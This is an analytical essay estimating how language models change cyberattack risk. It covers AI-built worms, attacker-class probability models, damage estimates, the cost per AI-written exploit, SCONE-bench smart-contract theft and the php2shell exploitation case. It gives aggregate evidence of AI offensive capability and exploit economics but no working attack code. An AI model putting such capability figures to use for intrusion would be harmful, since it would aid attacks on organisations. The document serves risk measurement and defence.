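This is a good reason not to assume that every dangerous worm needs elite exploits. Papernot points out in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that defenders could stop older worms by patching a fixed set of flaws, which doesn't work against a worm that picks a different flaw on each device. But the prototype is slow. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, a rate that turns one infected machine into 33 in about six hours. The prototype had a week to spread, on a network that the researchers had filled with known weaknesses. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, also expects real company networks to be harder to spread through than a laboratory network.

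So far, an elite exploit looks necessary for a worm that infects hundreds of thousands of machines in an afternoon, before anyone can react, but much less necessary for one that spreads over weeks.

### From abilities to the chance of an attack

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into the five classes from OC1 to OC5 and estimate two things for each. *Capability* is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could build a data-damaging worm within a year. *Willingness* is the chance that at least one member of the class would release such a worm in that year if able to. For class *i*, the chance of an attack is

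pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The chance that at least one class attacks is

P(attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the classes. Each term is the chance that one class doesn't attack, so the product is the chance that none does. Adding the pᵢ would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it. As before, the expected loss is the chance of an attack times its damage, and the marginal loss is the expected loss with uplift minus the baseline.

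As an invented example, suppose only two classes can attack today, with yearly chances of 5% and 2%. The chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the chance of an attack is 6.9%. A new language model then gives a third class a 15% chance. The chance of no attack falls to 0.931 × 0.85 = 0.791, and the chance of an attack rises to 20.9%. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected loss rises from $0.69 billion to $2.09 billion a year, so the marginal loss is about $1.4 billion. The new class adds 14 percentage points rather than 15 because in some years another class would have attacked anyway.

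The table shows Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for a world without further progress in AI. They split capability into writing the exploit and building the rest of the worm. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Class | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | Somebody is willing | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (OC1) | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
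| Lone professionals (OC2) | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | Under 0.01% |
| Criminal groups and similar (OC3) | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.1% |
| States such as North Korea (OC4) | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states (OC5) | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Few people today are both able to build a worm and willing to release it. Combining the rows gives about a 4% chance of an attack per year. Elite Exploit Uplift is worrying because it would give the ability to a group that almost certainly includes someone willing to use it.

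The willingness figures in the bottom three rows are low because of what happened to earlier attackers, all of whom have better uses for their skills. The Conficker worm infected about 10 million machines in 2008, and it drew so much attention that the Ukrainian criminals behind it never used it for a major attack. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. NotPetya spread back to companies in Russia.

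Halstead and Righetti put the same questions to four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), who were much less reassured. The median expert thought there was a 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing, and the median superforecaster put the chance for OC3 groups at 90%. Using each group's medians in the formula gives a yearly chance of about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters, though this is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. Two attacks have caused at least $1 billion since 2009, which works out at about 13% a year.

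The second column of the table has a large effect on the estimated loss. If a quarter of lone professionals could write the exploit but only 8% could build the rest of the worm, the class would have a 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7% chance of attacking. If the language model could also build the rest of the worm, the chance would be 0.25 × 0.85, or 21%. With every other class unchanged and $10 billion of damage per attack, the marginal loss would be about $160 million a year in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

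Halstead and Righetti expect a model that can write elite exploits to be good at the other tasks too, because both probably depend on general programming ability. That seems right, especially now that a Claude model has completed all of AISI's simulated network attacks. But it means the estimate is about models that can help with a whole worm, and a test of exploit writing measures only part of that ability.

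### How much damage a worm could do

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion and NotPetya cost $3 billion to $10 billion. Their headline figures are about $1 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya.

The figure for NotPetya comes mainly from a study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses reported by eight large companies, which came to $1.8 billion, then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that the attack hadn't affected. The customers lost a further $7.3 billion. This estimate may be too high, because some of the lost business went to competitors or came later, or too low, because the study leaves out Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections were. A second method starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, and gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

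There was no comparable study of WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti get their upper figure by assuming that each of its 230,000 infections cost as much as one of NotPetya's, about $17,000. WannaCry did less damage to each machine, so the true cost was presumably lower. They have little confidence in the $1 billion figure, which is scaled up from an estimate of what English hospitals lost.

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done much more damage. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped encrypting files if it did. A researcher registered the address after about seven hours, which ended most of the damage. NotPetya spread only within the networks it had entered, but a small change would have let it jump between networks as WannaCry did.

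It is hard to say how much worse the damage would be. Halstead and Righetti rightly reject a simple extrapolation from WannaCry, in which the worm keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours, infects 444 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, does $3.9 trillion of damage. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and owners start disconnecting theirs. The cost per machine may also fall, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest costs it less.

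Halstead and Righetti also scale NotPetya's effects on Ukraine up to the whole world. Using the minister's figure, they get $408 billion. Another official said that NotPetya had destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers, and they calculate that replacing the same share worldwide would cost $25 billion in hardware alone. But their inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, give $50 billion.

Halstead and Righetti give more weight to three scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. In these, ransomware infects between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and costs the world economy $85 billion, $159 billion or $193 billion. They treat about $150 billion as a rough upper limit today, because security has improved since 2017 and Microsoft said that no known Windows 10 user had caught WannaCry. However, the worm in the Lloyd's scenarios doesn't need an elite exploit, because it arrives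 by email and an employee has to download it. The top of the damage range therefore comes from a kind of worm that the estimate is supposed to exclude.

The bottom of the range isn't settled either. Halstead and Righetti use $10 billion when they discuss damages, but $1 billion when they calculate the results from the survey. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $39 billion for a range of $10 billion to $150 billion and $12 billion for a range of $1 billion to $150 billion, so the choice could change a typical result by a factor of three.

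### The estimates

Halstead and Righetti estimate that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The individual results have wide ranges, with the upper end 10 to 100 times the lower end.

That is much more than the increase in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, which was about $490 million a year even for a model that had saturated both benchmarks. Worm losses would also be concentrated in a few very bad years, whereas ransomware causes losses every year.

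Respondents also estimated the risk without using the formula. The median expert gave a 41% chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 with Elite Exploit Uplift. That is about 3.5 times the chance experts gave without it, which implies a baseline of about 12%. The median superforecaster gave 15%, about 3 times the chance without it, which implies a baseline of about 5%. At $10 billion or more per attack, these increases of 29 and 10 percentage points add at least $2.9 billion and $1 billion a year in expected damage, which fits the result from the formula.

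The median expert's estimate of the total damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausibly high and put more weight on the other methods.

The methods agree, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent. The respondents had all received a 16-page version of an earlier draft, without its estimates, as background. Halstead and Righetti also moved their own figures towards the survey's where the evidence on an attacker's abilities was unclear. The respondents' agreement with them that elite exploits are the bottleneck is therefore weaker evidence than if the two groups had reached that view separately.

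### Which way the assumptions push the result

The most important assumption is probably that every attacker in a class has the same ability. Under the Elite Exploit Uplift condition, a quarter of lone professionals can write elite exploits, so it is certain that thousands of them can. The formula instead treats this as a 25% chance that the whole class can and a 75% chance that nobody in it can.

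The number of willing attackers then matters a lot, but the formula leaves it out. Suppose that ten lone professionals want to release a worm, and that the language model handles everything except the exploit. If their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one of them is in the quarter who can write the exploit is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The formula can't give more than 25%, whether there are ten such people or a thousand. At $10 billion per attack, the expected cost is $9.4 billion a year, while the formula gives at most $2.5 billion.

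This lowers the estimate, perhaps by a lot. The effect would be smaller if people who want to cause mass destruction were less skilled than other professionals, or less able to persist at something for three months, which is quite plausible. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate figure for the number of actors might have been better.

Counting only the first attack also makes the estimate too low. Halstead and Righetti do this because a first attack might inspire copycats or frighten everyone into improving their security, and they can't predict which. But even if security improves, later attacks can't do negative damage, so leaving them out can only lower the total. In 2017, an estimate made this way would have included WannaCry, which cost about $1 billion, and missed NotPetya, which came 46 days later and cost about ten times as much.

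The formula also treats the classes as independent, which has the opposite effect. Both attacks in 2017 followed from the same leak, and a war could make several states willing to attack at once. If attacks cluster, more years pass without any, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. This makes little difference with probabilities as small as those in the table, but it would matter more if several classes had a high chance of attacking.

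The estimate is also higher because it assumes that defenders don't benefit and that the model is released with open weights and no safeguards. A company that intends to sell access and refuse dangerous requests should expect a lower marginal loss.

A single company's share might be smaller still. The $1 billion to $10 billion figure is relative to a world in which AI stopped improving, so it better describes the cost of the ability becoming widespread than the cost of any particular release.

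### Have current models met the condition?

Halstead and Righetti don't think the release of Mythos Preview met the condition, because the public never had a version without strong safeguards. They haven't studied the model's abilities in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would meet it.

Mythos Preview's published exploits come close to having all four features. The one for FreeBSD works remotely, needs no action from the user and gives full control of the machine, but too few people use FreeBSD for it to reach 10 million systems. Windows easily has enough users, but the eight exploit chains the model wrote for it only raise the privileges of an attacker who already has access to the machine. Halstead and Righetti know of no exploit from the model that has all four. They also point out that expert teams with very large computing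 budgets produced these results, but the condition is about one moderately skilled person.

That assessment dates from mid-2026, and models have improved a great deal since. GPT-6 Astra's exploit chain against V8 wouldn't count as elite either, because a browser exploit usually needs the victim to open a web page. But the chain makes it less likely that models lack the basic skills.

A direct test would settle the question, but it would be expensive. If 100 professionals each worked for three months, rather than the eight hours each participant had in RAND's trial, the test would take 25 years of labour. The researchers would also have elite exploits for widely used software, which they would have to keep secure until the vendors had fixed the flaws.

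## What does an exploit cost to produce, and when does it pay?

Halstead and Righetti had to ask people how willing attackers would be to release a worm. For attackers who want money, arithmetic gives part of the answer. An attack is profitable on average if

chance of success × money obtained > model + labour + infrastructure + expected cost of being caught

Infrastructure includes rented servers and web addresses. The last term is the chance of an arrest multiplied by what it would cost the attacker, and it can easily be larger than the others. For example, a 1% chance of losing $500,000 adds $5,000 to the cost of every attack.

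In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success and a success brings in $165,000 on average, so the expected income per attempt is about $10,600. A group that paid $2,000 for a new exploit each time would spend about a fifth of its income on exploits. If it used the same exploit for all 200 of its attempts in a year, the exploit would cost $10 per attempt, or about 0.1% of its income.

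The condition depends on what the attacker gains, but a risk estimate has to measure what the victims lose. In the ransomware scenario, victims lose about five times what the criminals collect, and for WannaCry the ratio was about 4,000. So the condition can help predict which attacks are likely, but not how much harm they would do. It is also of little use for predicting attacks by states and vandals, who may be willing to attack at a loss.

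### SCONE-bench

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to their code. A flaw in one can let a stranger withdraw other people's money, so an exploit's value can be measured exactly. SCONE-bench uses this to score models in dollars. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the original version from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model gets a contract's source code and has an hour to find the flaw and write an exploit. A program then runs the exploit on a copy of the blockchain and measures the money the attacker's account gains.

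The model starts with a million units of cryptocurrency, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices. Few thieves have that much, though they can sometimes borrow large sums for a single transaction.

Counting the dollars taken can reveal differences between models that solve the same task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it attacked every pool of money with the same flaw.

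For the May 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the models' training data ended. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and only the best attempt counted. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model.

Cheng and colleagues also plotted each Anthropic model's total against its release date. For models since Opus 4.5, they found that the total doubled every 0.7 months, or about every three weeks. The total on this test can't keep growing at that rate for a year, which would multiply it about 145,000-fold, from $35 million to $5 trillion. Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12 contracts, so a later model could raise the total only by getting more money out of each.

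Even as a description of the past, the doubling time depends heavily on a few large contracts. Suppose that eleven of twelve contracts hold $100,000 each and the twelfth holds $20 million. One model exploits the eleven small ones, and a model released three months later exploits all twelve. The total rises from $1.1 million to $21.1 million, which is a doubling time of 0.7 months. If the earlier model had missed one of the small contracts instead, the newer model would still have exploited one more contract, but the total would have risen only from $21.0 million to $21.1 million.

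The real totals are lopsided too. In the original study, two of the 19 recent contracts that models exploited accounted for 92% of the money. In the May version, only Mythos Preview could exploit the Makina contract, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit Truebit. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found almost no relationship between how complicated a contract was and how much its exploit earned, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. Cheng and colleagues calculated the margin of error for their trend by resampling the models and not the contracts, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty that comes from a few contracts dominating the total.

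The $35 million also isn't money that AI would add to crime, since human thieves had already exploited these contracts. And an attacker doesn't start with a list of contracts that are known to be vulnerable. Xiao, Killian and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, which is much closer to the break-even condition. In October 2025 they had GPT-5 check 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws, once each, in simulation:

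- The whole search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.
- It found two exploitable contracts, at a cost of $1,738 each.
- The two exploits earned $3,694 in simulated money, which left a profit of $109 each.

This is almost exactly break-even, before counting labour. The result also comes from only two finds. One was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. Four days after GPT-5 found the other, a real attacker exploited it and got about $1,000.

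When profits are this small, even a modest fall in costs can raise them a lot. Halving the model cost would have raised the total profit from $218 to almost $2,000. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model had to process and write to produce a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models.

### The cost of a working exploit

For ordinary software, several published tests give both the number of working exploits and the bill for using the model.

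| Target and model | Working exploits | Model cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | About $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Windows kernel, Mythos Preview | 8 | $15,700 | $1,960 |
| Linux kernel, GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 166 | $513,690 | $3,090 |
| Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber (October) | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

The Firefox figure comes from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The model already had the flaws to exploit. The test also removed the browser's sandbox, so the exploits wouldn't have worked against a normal copy of Firefox. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave 21 Windows patches, but not the source code, to Mythos Preview.

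In the October run on Linux, the model also had to find the flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the total cost at $1,213,430 in API credits, which pay for use of the model. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*, this paid for an automated process of finding flaws, confirming them, writing exploits and writing patches, though an attacker could skip the patches.

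In the fifth stage, OpenAI's security researchers review the results. The bill doesn't include their salaries or, presumably, the work of building the system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in an early run, reviewers found that 20 of 200 successful exploits had used a different flaw from the assigned one. As in ExploitGym, this difference wouldn't matter to an attacker.

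Counting only the 588 zero-days among the 948 flaws, the cost is about $2,060 each.

The cost of producing an exploit should always include failed runs. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that 1,000 runs against OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Each run cost under $20 on average, but nobody could have known beforehand which runs would succeed.

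The two Linux rows of the table make the fairer comparison. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* gives the cost of the July run, and by these figures the cost per exploit fell by 59% in about three months. The first and last rows, which show a fall of only a third since early 2026, aren't directly comparable because the October exploits worked with standard Linux protections switched on, while the Firefox ones didn't have to get past the sandbox. OpenAI also tried its system on a hardened version of Linux and got 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, so the extra defences didn't make exploits much more expensive.

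The saving in skilled labour may be larger than any of these sums. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Previously, an attacker would have had to hire a specialist for weeks or months.

However, $2,000 doesn't cover the full cost of a break-in. The Windows and Linux exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out that attackers in a real campaign also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

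### What exploits sell for

A model saves an attacker money only if making an exploit with it costs less than buying one. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) quotes criminal-market prices from the Russian security company BI.ZONE. Exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, depending partly on how many other buyers get the same one. At those prices, an attacker who makes one for $2,000 saves little or nothing. Zero-day exploits for company equipment, or for gaining higher privileges, start at $50,000 and can cost more than $100,000, so the saving could be very large.

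Sellers ask for more in individual advertisements. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) lists a WordPress zero-day at $105,000 and one for Microsoft's Exchange email server at $200,000. These are asking prices for goods that may not work, so they are weaker evidence than sales records would be.

The most powerful exploits sell for far more, mostly to governments. Halstead and Righetti found that brokers pay $1 million to $9 million for elite exploits, and they think the market value is on the order of $10 million. ForkLog reports that one broker offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action from its owner. These prices aren't comparable with the $1,280 for a Linux exploit, because an exploit of that kind is at most one link in the chain of exploits that such an attack requires.

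OpenAI compared its Linux exploits with contest prizes, which are a closer match. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for exploits of this type. At those prices, all 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times what they cost. That is surely more than anyone could earn. Exploits for the 360 flaws that weren't new would presumably earn nothing, which lowers the range to about $12 million to $41 million. And nobody would keep paying the same price for hundreds of similar exploits. Google's contest for Linux exploits had accepted only 26 zero-days of this kind in 2026, according to Help Net Security.

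An exploit is also hard to sell. Buyers want to test it first, but after the test they have it and no longer need to pay. Halstead and Righetti argue that this lets sellers of unreliable exploits drive down prices until those with good ones leave the market. The group that stole EternalBlue tried to auction its collection of NSA tools in 2016 for $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. Bidders didn't know exactly what was in the collection, had to pay even if they lost and could expect attention from the police. So a criminal who gets a model to write an exploit worth millions may still be unable to sell it for that much.

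BI.ZONE reported in August that exploit prices on criminal markets had stayed steady. If many criminals could make a $50,000 exploit for $2,000, the price ought to fall. BI.ZONE attributes the steady prices to known AI tools not yet being able to write a finished exploit. By August the best models could, but few criminals could use them without safeguards, which seems a better explanation. A sudden drop in prices would be a good sign that more criminals could.

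### Turning access into money

A theft from a smart contract is complete once the exploit has run, because the thief already has cryptocurrency to spend. Xiao, Killian and colleagues point out that these contracts run entirely in software, with no human involved. Schneier argues in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that a human process is itself a security feature. For example, a bank employee can question a strange payment and sometimes reverse it.

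An exploit against a company gives the attacker only access. They still have to find something valuable to hold for ransom or sell. Some customers pay for access directly. *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites a March 2025 US indictment alleging that the Chinese hacking company i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. But i-Soon had government customers, which most criminals don't have.

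The work that follows a break-in limits how far income can grow with the number of exploits. If a ransomware group could break into ten times as many firms, it would also need to search ten times as many networks and conduct ten times as many negotiations, and most victims would still refuse to pay. Its income would grow tenfold only if a model could help with those tasks too.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound on the economic impact of models' wider hacking abilities, because attacking smart contracts takes many of the same skills as attacking other software. Although the skills probably transfer to some extent, the dollar figures don't. A model that can steal $35 million from smart contracts might earn its user much less by attacking companies, yet cause those companies far more than $35 million in damage.

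### Targets that were not worth the effort before

Cheaper exploits can still lead to more attacks, because they lower the value a target must have to be worth attacking. An attacker can also spread the cost of an exploit over every target that uses the same software. The lowest value worth attacking is then

(exploit cost ÷ number of targets + other costs per target) ÷ chance of success

As an invented example, suppose that other costs are $500 per target and that one attack in ten succeeds:

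| Targets for the same exploit | Lowest value if the exploit costs $50,000 | Lowest value if it costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $505,000 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $5,200 |
| 10,000 | $5,050 | $5,002 |

The price of an exploit makes almost no difference to whether attacking widely used software pays. But when only one company uses a program, an attacker can now profit from a target worth a twentieth as much as before. Small firms with unusual or custom-built software have had some protection because nobody would spend months attacking them, and they could lose it. Attackers often can't get the source code of such programs, but Mythos Preview's Windows exploits show that a model can sometimes write an exploit without it.

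Speed matters as well as cost, because an exploit for a patched flaw loses value as people install the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues compared their results with the schedule of Microsoft's automatic update service, which takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines enrolled in it. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the first machine received the update. The researchers expect medical devices and industrial control systems to become more exposed, since their owners often can't install patches quickly.

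AI may already be having a small effect. According to BI.ZONE, the share of targeted attacks that exploited a vulnerability fell from 13% to 7% in 2025 and rose to 9% in the first part of 2026. The company suggests AI as one possible cause of the rise, but the share is still below 13%, so the rise could easily be ordinary variation.

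## How many working exploits lead to attacks?

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. Vendors and other organisations had published more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) takes these figures from VulnCheck, a security company that keeps a catalogue of flaws with evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

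The number of published flaws has doubled, but the number exploited has risen by less because a smaller share was exploited than last year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025. That is about 1.8% of the flaws published that year. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had added 1,363, which is 54% more than in all of 2025, with six weeks of the year left.

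Most of that rise came after June. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. That was only 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Garrity concluded that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped, but that it was too early to know whether exploitation would catch up. Subtracting the 495 from the November total leaves 868 for the next four and a half months, or 6.4 a day, compared with 2.7 a day in the first half. The number of flaws published per day rose by about the same factor. So exploitation seems to have caught up since July, unless VulnCheck also added many older cases.

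The 1.4% compares flaws of any age that attackers were first seen exploiting this year with flaws published this year, so it is not the share of this year's flaws that attackers have exploited. The share for a single year's flaws is lower. Of more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, attackers exploited 422 that year, or 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the two counts because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published but not the number exploited.

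For a model that writes exploits, the more relevant figure is the share of flaws with a working exploit that attackers go on to use. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. Even if these included all 422 exploited flaws, the share would be only 4%. But much of this code is AI-generated, and some of it doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject supposed exploits on GitHub because they contain no exploit code. The share for working exploits must therefore be higher than the share calculated from these counts, but the counts aren't enough to tell how much higher.

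Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is weak evidence that AI adds little danger. Researchers found most of these flaws and reported them to the vendor, so the figure doesn't measure what attackers do with flaws they find themselves. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could also be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

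A small share of flaws can still cause a large share of the harm. In Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026). BI.ZONE's figure for targeted attacks in early 2026 was only 9%, so the share depends heavily on whose incidents are counted. One flaw in a popular product can matter more than a thousand others, so multiplying the number of exploits by 1.4% or 4% won't give a useful estimate of attacks.

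### Lists and forecasts of exploitation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a list of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021, and federal agencies have to fix the flaws on it by a deadline. Since June 2026 the deadline has depended on four factors, which KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) sets out: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker gets. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

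CISA's list is reliable but very incomplete. It included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws published in 2026 by early November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait, and in the first half of the year it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them. CISA had listed 12 of the 61. No list can include a flaw if nobody noticed the attacks that used it, so some of the most valuable zero-days are missing. The list also gives each flaw one entry, regardless of how many victims were attacked.

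The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a daily score for each registered vulnerability. A statistical model calculates the score from facts such as the vendor, the vulnerability's age and whether exploit code is public, based on how often attackers tried to exploit similar vulnerabilities in the past. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a score of 2%, we should expect attackers to try to exploit about 20 of them within 30 days.

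EPSS scores are a useful baseline, but they have several weaknesses for predicting what a new language model will change. Zero-days have no score because nobody has registered them. The scores predict attempted break-ins, not successful ones. They also depend on attackers' past behaviour, so they could be too low if a model makes exploits much cheaper to develop and attackers start using flaws they would once have ignored. The flood of fake exploit code could instead make the scores too high, by making flaws look easier to attack than they are.

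### php2shell

A case from October 2026 shows that attempted break-ins can far outnumber successful ones. Php2shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Together, the flaws can let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. A researcher at the security firm Calif found them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's developers had known about the underlying bug for two years but hadn't considered it urgent, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

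Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP released the patches, and doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. On 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that the web company had logged about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaw by midday on 22 October, and that senders had labelled about a third of this traffic as defensive. Cloudflare, which handles far more traffic, counted millions of attempts.

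Many people expected a wave of hacked websites, and some governments took their sites offline as a precaution. But by 26 October there was no public evidence of mass exploitation. CISA added both flaws to its list that day without naming a victim. Palo Alto Networks' researchers reported that attackers had used php2shell to breach a European government, then withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. The best public evidence of exploitation came from decoy servers, where an attacker had run code.

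Hacktron, a security company, argues that the flaws are serious but hard to use, while some security professionals concluded that vendors and AI companies had exaggerated the danger. The attacker has to work out the exact version of PHP and how the server handles requests, then corrupt the server's memory without being able to see it. An exploit for one setup usually fails on another. Hacktron gave five language models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in six hours for $131. The other three, all open-weight models, failed. The times are rough because Hacktron tested one target and published one run per model, but they show that even a working exploit can need hours of work from a very strong model before it is useful against a particular server.

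Hacktron also suggests that attackers may struggle to make money from what they steal. A simpler explanation, from Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, is that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later (Information Age, *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*).

O'Reilly was right to be cautious. The security company Dream later reported that Chinese attackers had broken into 25 servers, some belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the campaign began on 23 October, two days after the patch, while people were still debating whether anyone could exploit the flaws. The attackers combined php2shell with a Linux flaw from May and concentrated on Palo Alto firewalls running an old version of the software. They went from first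 connection to lasting control in less than 15 minutes.

This fits Hacktron's explanation quite well. Firewalls of the same model and version are presumably very similar, so a skilled group could adapt the exploit once and use it many times. Ordinary websites vary much more. Twenty-five servers is a tiny fraction of the tens of millions that were vulnerable, so people who doubted there would be mass exploitation were right about October, though not about whether the flaws were dangerous. A risk estimate based on attempts would have been wrong by a factor of many thousands, and one based on confirmed victims in the first week would have been zero.

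### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an exploit becoming available and a system being patched. A model can widen this window by producing the exploit sooner. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real flaw.

Suppose that owners patch 90% of systems within 30 days, at a constant rate, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining unpatched systems gets the patch each day. After *t* days the unpatched share is

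10^(−t/30)

Adding up the unpatched systems over every day from the start of the attacks gives a number of unpatched system-days. If attacks begin on day *s*, this total is proportional to 10^(−s/30). Beginning on day 1 instead of day 14 therefore multiplies it by

10^(−1/30) ÷ 10^(−14/30) = 10^(13/30) ≈ 2.7

The result depends heavily on how owners patch. The table repeats the calculation for a million systems over one year.

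| Patching | Attacks from day 1 (million system-days) | Attacks from day 14 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% within 30 days | 12.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Half within 43 days | 60.9 | 49.3 | 1.2 |
| Half the systems as in the first row, the other half never | 188 | 178 | 1.06 |

The second row uses Verizon's latest median time to patch, which rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). On the same assumptions, that slowdown alone increases exposure by about a third, more than starting the attacks 13 days earlier does. But some organisations are getting faster. Customers of the security company Synack cut their average time to fix a flaw from 63 days to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). They pay for regular testing, so they are probably not typical.

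Php2shell was closest to the bottom row. Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two days after the patch, then the rate fell sharply. Nearly a week after disclosure, about a quarter of the services with a visible version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million were still vulnerable, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The counts rely on the version a server reports, which is often wrong. Most PHP installations run versions that PHP's developers no longer support, so many may stay vulnerable for years. For those systems, getting the exploit from a model on day 1 rather than day 14 makes little difference.

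How soon an exploit arrives matters much more for organisations that patch quickly. A bank that installs every patch within ten days is never exposed to an exploit that arrives on day 14, but is exposed for up to nine days to one that arrives on day 1. Faster exploits add few system-days of exposure to the total, but the added exposure falls on careful owners, whose systems may be the most valuable to attack.

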